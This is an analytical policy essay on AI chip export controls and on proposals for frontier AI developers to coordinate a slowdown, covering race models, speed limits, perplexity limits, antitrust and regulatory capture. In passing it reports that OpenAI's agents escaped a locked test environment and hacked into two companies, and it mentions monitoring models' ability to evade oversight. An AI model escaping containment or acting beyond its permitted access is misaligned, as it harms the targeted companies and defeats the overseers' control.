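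Opponents of H200 sales expected them to fill Chinese data centres with American chips, and supporters expected them to keep Chinese developers on American technology, but in 2026 Beijing prevented both. An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, so if the 600,000 figure is right, China left more computing power in Hong Kong than Huawei shipped in a year at its late-2025 rate. It apparently preferred to guarantee customers for Chinese chip makers. Earlier American controls may have encouraged this choice, since a buyer that has lost its supply once has good reason not to depend on it again. If so, Washington could not have undone the effect by selling freely in 2026.

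### Would buyers turn to China?

People who warn that export controls will drive customers to Chinese suppliers often point to Huawei's 5G equipment. Huawei sold complete mobile networks at low prices, often with loans from Chinese state banks, and became the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment. Many countries in Africa, Asia and the Middle East still use its networks despite years of American warnings.

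Huawei had won most of its customers before Washington restricted its supplies in 2019, so American export controls did not cause its success. No American company made a complete competing network, and buyers chose between Huawei and suppliers such as Ericsson and Nokia. The controls later helped push Huawei out of Britain, an important market. In January 2020 Britain decided to let Huawei keep a limited part in its 5G networks. That May the United States cut the company off from chips made with American technology, and in July Britain, no longer confident in Huawei's supplies, ordered operators to remove its 5G equipment by the end of 2027. The better lesson from 5G is that price, finance and early availability win customers, and that networks are hard to replace once in place.

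The United States makes better AI chips than China, which has few to spare for export. At Humain's ratio of processors to power, the first 200 megawatts of the UAE's campus would hold about 64,000 Nvidia processors. If each does about 2.5 times as much work as an H100, Huawei would have to supply the equivalent of 160,000 H100s to match them, more than the 132,000 it shipped to all its customers in the last quarter of 2025. Matching the full 5 gigawatts would take Huawei about seven and a half years at that rate. It has probably expanded production since then, but it also has to supply a Chinese market that has far too few chips.

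The few known attempts to sell abroad are consistent with this. ServerNews reports that Huawei tried to sell its AI processors to the UAE while American approval was delayed, but the UAE waited for Nvidia. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system that would use 3,000 Huawei processors, but the government backed away from the announcement almost immediately. Malaysia may have done so as much from fear of Washington as from a preference for Nvidia.

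Chinese models have done much better abroad than Chinese chips. They accounted for most of the usage on OpenRouter in July 2026, although that marketplace does not show what ministries use. American chip controls can explain only part of this success, because the models are cheap or free and run on Nvidia's processors. A country can therefore depend on China for models and on the United States for chips. This may be the best arrangement available to a non-aligned government, since neither supplier controls the whole system. Countries that buy American chips will also not necessarily use American models.

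The five countries in the November rule will be a better test than the Gulf, because their companies now face real obstacles to buying from Nvidia. If they order Chinese chips in large numbers once Huawei has some to export, that will support the critics of broad controls. If they rent from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which need no licence, the controls will have kept them on American technology and made them more dependent on three companies.

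## Proposals for leading developers to slow down together

A few strong rivals can agree on safety more easily than many developers could, but each fears that another will release first. In 2026, people at the leading American developers proposed several ways to slow down together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties each follow their own interest and both end up worse off.

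Suppose two equally good developers, A and B, are about to release new models. Each can finish its safety tests or cut them short to release sooner. The invented figures below are profits in billions of dollars, with A's profit first.

| | B finishes testing | B cuts testing short |
|---|---|---|
| A finishes testing | 5, 5 | 1, 7 |
| A cuts testing short | 7, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever B does, A earns more by cutting its tests short: $7 billion instead of $5 billion if B tests fully, and $2 billion instead of $1 billion if B doesn't. B is in the same position, so both cut their tests and earn $2 billion each, although each would have earned $5 billion if both had tested fully. The table leaves out the public's losses. If a hasty release helps criminals break into hospital computer systems, the developers bear only part of the losses.

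Future releases give the companies a reason to cooperate. If A breaks the agreement and B responds by cutting its own tests from then on, A gains $2 billion once and loses $3 billion at every later release. This deters A only if B notices the breach and A cares about later releases. A developer has less reason to fear retaliation if it expects AI to speed up its research enough to put it permanently ahead.

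### How the number of competitors changes the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among any number of teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that no disaster follows. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

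Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only with a safety level below s − Δ, so winning is worth less than s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team therefore holds back as long as

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which means s ≤ Δ/e

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing, so it chooses Δ/e, or complete safety if its lead is larger than e. With more teams, the best two tend to be closer together, and the leader can afford less safety. For μ = 1, averaging over all possible gaps gives these chances of disaster:

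| Teams | Full enmity (e = 1) | Half enmity (e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 67% | 42% |
| 3 | 75% | 53% |
| 4 | 80% | 61% |
| 10 | 91% | 82% |

In the model, the first rival adds most of the risk. Reducing four hostile teams to two lowers the chance of disaster from 80 to 67 percent, but halving the hostility among all four lowers it further, to 61 percent. This is a reason to prefer cooperation to mergers. Felstead (2025) cites the model in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* to argue that joint safety work can reduce hostility between developers and give each a stake in the others' standards.

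More teams also raise the danger if no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can lower the danger when capability matters much more than skimping on safety. Armstrong and colleagues also found that more information generally makes the race more dangerous, which complicates any agreement that relies on companies disclosing their progress.

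The percentages are not forecasts for today's developers. The model has a single race with one winner, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Google release AI systems repeatedly and share the market. It also leaves out customers who might prefer a safer product, and governments.

### Who pays for safety

Gertz and Kilcrease expect businesses and governments to buy more cautiously than consumers, who often cannot judge how safe a product is and do not bear all the harm it causes. When a developer uses a model only internally, it has no outside customers to make demands. In the payoff table, if customers took $3 billion of business away from any developer that cut its tests short, A would earn $4 billion by cutting its tests short while B finished, and $5 billion if both finished. A would also earn more by finishing if B cut its tests short.

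However, customers pay mainly for safety that protects them. A bank wants a model that doesn't invent figures or leak its files, but it gains little from a classifier that stops a stranger from learning how to make a pathogen. Commercial demand therefore probably encourages developers to improve reliability more than to prevent misuse.

Safeguards also cost money because they reportedly use 5 to 16 percent of inference computing. If a developer charges $1.00 for work that costs 40 cents to run, removing them would save 2 to 6.4 cents and raise its margin by 3 to 11 percent. If the work costs 90 cents, removing them would save 4.5 to 14.4 cents and raise the margin by 45 to 144 percent. For a profitable frontier developer, delay probably matters more than these running costs. A company that expects to earn $500 million a month from a new model gives up $1 billion by testing it for two more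 months.

Researchers can also put pressure on developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits chose Anthropic for its safety practices. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then become much more interested in the same practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top". It requires researchers to have several good employers to choose from, so a monopoly would weaken it. Amodei's evidence is his own experience of hiring. He accepts that commercial competition also pushes standards down and that Anthropic speeds up the whole field by being ahead.

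### The July letter and Amodei's speed limit

On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a mechanism that could coordinate a worldwide pause, according to Axios. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies.

A week later, employees of several developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Amodei (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), and more than 1,200 a day later (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. OpenAI's statement of support, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open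 Letter*, also placed the need for a slowdown "at some point in the future". People who disagreed about whether to slow down now could therefore sign the same letter.

In September Amodei called for a slowdown. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reports that major developers backed him, while policymakers' reactions were mixed. Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with employee-level access, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of development, and that the United States seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators.

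Amodei's November plan would put much of this into law. It has five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. Under the speed limit, a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic already has a 14-day version of this wait. Amodei opposes stopping development altogether because he thinks that AI can be built safely, that it offers great benefits, and that authoritarian states must not build it first.

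The wait would not stop research, because the older model could go on helping. Suppose the next model requires 180 days of work at the speed that the older model allows, and the new model would make that work faster:

| Effect of the new model on research speed | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast | 90 days | 97 days | 120 days | 135 days |
| Ten times as fast | 18 days | 31 days | 72 days | 99 days |

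A 60-day wait makes the project a third longer if AI speeds up research twofold, and four times as long if the speed-up is tenfold. The rule therefore has the most effect when AI is speeding up research sharply, which is what Amodei wants to control. Somebody would have to decide which models are "much stronger", and a developer could try to avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps.

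### OpenAI's proposal for a limit measured by perplexity

Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based partly on perplexity on 22 November. Developers would promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a stated milestone. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit.

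Perplexity is another way to express pretraining loss. If a model gives the correct next tokens in a text the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. The model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Better models have lower perplexity, so the proposed limit is a minimum. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

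On 4 December Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures and welcomed shared measures, but described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, sets out these drawbacks.

Loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A perplexity limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

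Developers could also make the figure look worse while giving up almost nothing. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It gives any token containing that letter a probability of zero, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite. A developer could cheat more subtly by halving the probability of every real token and giving the rest to nonsense tokens. In the example above, this would raise perplexity from 4 to 8, but a program that ignored the nonsense tokens would restore the original model exactly.

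Larsen and colleagues think auditors would probably catch crude tricks by reading the training code and data and briefly retraining a model to bring out hidden abilities. But a company may have honest reasons to change how it divides text into tokens or what it trains a model to predict, and either change can make the figures hard to compare.

Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce unwanted behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research.

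The scores for o1 and o3 are strong evidence against using perplexity alone. They come from a competitor of OpenAI, but Pachocki had himself listed progress outside pretraining as a weakness and proposed other measurements alongside perplexity. Larsen and colleagues still support a perplexity limit because it would slow progress somewhat and establish a standard that developers could improve. They would want a third party to enforce it, which Pachocki's post does not provide for. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls OpenAI's principles a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is fair until OpenAI specifies a numerical limit and who will judge whether it has been met.

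### Which joint acts antitrust law may forbid

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, covers agreements between companies that remain independent. Courts treat some of these, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, as illegal without examining their effects. They usually treat a bare agreement to limit output the same way, because scarcity also raises prices. For most other kinds of cooperation, courts weigh the benefits to competition against the harm.

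A joint promise not to train better models looks a lot like a limit on output, and it could be very profitable. Suppose three developers each earn $10 billion a year after running costs and spend $9 billion of that on their next models. If they all stopped development for a year and kept their customers, each company's profit would rise from $1 billion to $10 billion, and customers would lose a year of improvements.

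Good intentions may not protect developers from antitrust liability. In 1978, in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. In 1969, the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using joint research to delay pollution-control equipment, and the carmakers settled. Developers could argue that a pause after a dangerous discovery is different because it is short and improves the eventual product.

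Felstead surveys the forms that cooperation between developers could take. Their likely legal risks differ greatly:

| Joint act | Effect on each company's freedom | Likely antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Testing each other's models | Each still decides what to release | Low |
| Reporting accidents and near misses | Each still decides how to respond | Low, if reports omit business plans |
| Sharing safety methods | Each still decides whether to use them | Low to moderate |
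| Exchanging prices or unreleased product plans | Each can match its rivals without a formal agreement | High |
| Pausing above an agreed danger threshold | None may continue until the group's condition is met | High without legal protection |

Companies that share information about a fault can still compete to fix it faster, whereas a pause prevents this. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without agreeing to delay any. Six companies also exchange safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. But sharing information can also help companies collude. If each knows when the others plan to train their next models, they can all wait without a written agreement.

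A safe harbour is a rule that protects specified conduct from legal action. Felstead suggests basing one on existing laws for joint research and information sharing. Under the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, courts weigh a research venture's benefits, and partners that register it with the government face ordinary rather than triple damages. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected companies that shared information about cyber threats. A version for AI could protect joint tests and incident reports, and perhaps a temporary pause that an outside body approves. Agreements on prices or customers would remain illegal.

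Uncertainty about antitrust law can deter even lawful cooperation. Anthropic asked for official guidance in 2024, the same year the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Gertz and Kilcrease also want the government to explain what AI companies may coordinate. Companies can avoid much of the problem by acting alone, and Kaplan says laboratories could adopt Pachocki's limits individually. But if each promises to stop only if the others do, a court might infer an agreement. Companies would face less antitrust risk if Congress imposed the limit, because complying with a law is not a conspiracy.

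Legal protection would not make companies willing to share everything. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) could state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. Letting an evaluator see the secrets but publish only a judgement is a reasonable compromise. It reduces the danger that disclosure will intensify the race, as it does in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, but it requires rivals to trust the evaluator.

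### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules that govern them for their own benefit at the public's expense. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, similarly describes Amodei as asking the government to impose his own proposed rules on every frontier developer, and reports that the idea was poorly received outside Anthropic.

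Sacks's charge is plausible because compliance has fixed costs. If assessments and audits cost $50 million a year, they take 0.1% of revenue for a developer that earns $50 billion, but half for one that earns $100 million. The large developer may gain more from having fewer rivals than it spends on compliance. Its staff also know the technology better than most officials, so they are likely to influence how officials define a dangerous model.

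Amodei's main answer is that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for safety, and that it has begun to follow the plan voluntarily. Supporters can also cite the July letter, signed by employees of several competing companies. The letter is evidence of sincere concern, but agreement among established rivals does not rule out capture, since all of them could benefit from keeping newcomers out.

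The 60-to-90-day wait would burden the leaders most, because only a company with a much stronger model has to observe it. The charge applies better to audits and risk assessments, and lawmakers could address much of it by exempting developers below a certain size or capability. But small companies can also build dangerous models, so an exemption based on capability would be safer than one based on revenue.

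Open-weight developers have particular reason to worry, because a rule requiring companies to control their models after release would in practice forbid publishing the weights. Anthropic did not sign a July letter defending open weights, but responded that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" (Willison, 2026). Amodei does, however, want a crackdown on large-scale distillation.

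### How a pause could entrench its members, or fail

Companies that join a pause lose the advantage that lets them charge more if the pause holds them at a fixed level of capability while followers catch up. They will therefore want the agreement to hold followers back too, for example through licences that a newcomer would struggle to obtain. If it did, customers would have fewer suppliers, and governments would have less power to refuse a supplier's terms.

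Members can also build up an advantage during the pause. Larsen and colleagues warn that under a perplexity limit, companies would keep finding better training methods without using them in larger models. When the limit ended, members could apply all these methods at once and move far ahead of newcomers. The sudden jump could also be more dangerous than steady progress. If a spy stole the methods earlier, an outsider could make the jump while members were still waiting. Larsen and colleagues would also limit research on training methods, but this research is harder to inspect than training runs.

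How long the leaders can pause without losing their position depends on how far behind the outsiders are. If the leaders stop for a year and a Chinese open-weight developer is three months behind, it reaches their level after three months. If it then advances at half the leaders' former speed because it has nobody left to copy, it ends the year four and a half months ahead. The leaders could stop for longer in cybersecurity, where open models lag further behind. Outsiders might slow down by much more than half, so they would not necessarily overtake the leaders.

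An agreement with China would reduce this danger, but the two countries may want different rules. A fixed ceiling would let Chinese developers catch up and then hold everyone at the same level, while a waiting period between models would let the leaders stay ahead as long as outsiders had to wait too. Washington has little reason to accept a ceiling that ends its lead, and Beijing has little reason to accept a waiting period while the United States also restricts China's access to chips. A hotline for reporting AI incidents is easier to agree on because neither side has to give up capability to use it. In November Amodei welcomed the White House's steps to set one up with China.

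Both sides would also need to detect cheating. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ calculations in a single training run, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). At typical efficiency, about 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors could perform that many calculations in three months. Inspectors could miss a cluster of that size among a large company's other machines, especially if they did not know what each machine was doing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers disclose how they divide their computing power between uses, but inspectors would need access to the underlying records to verify the figures.

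A pause agreed between American developers would give allied and non-aligned states more time to repair software and prepare their institutions, even though those states would not be party to the agreement. They would also wait longer for better medicines and other benefits. If Chinese open-weight developers did not join, these states could keep downloading better models, and a ministry that the American companies had refused to serve would have little reason to want the pause extended.
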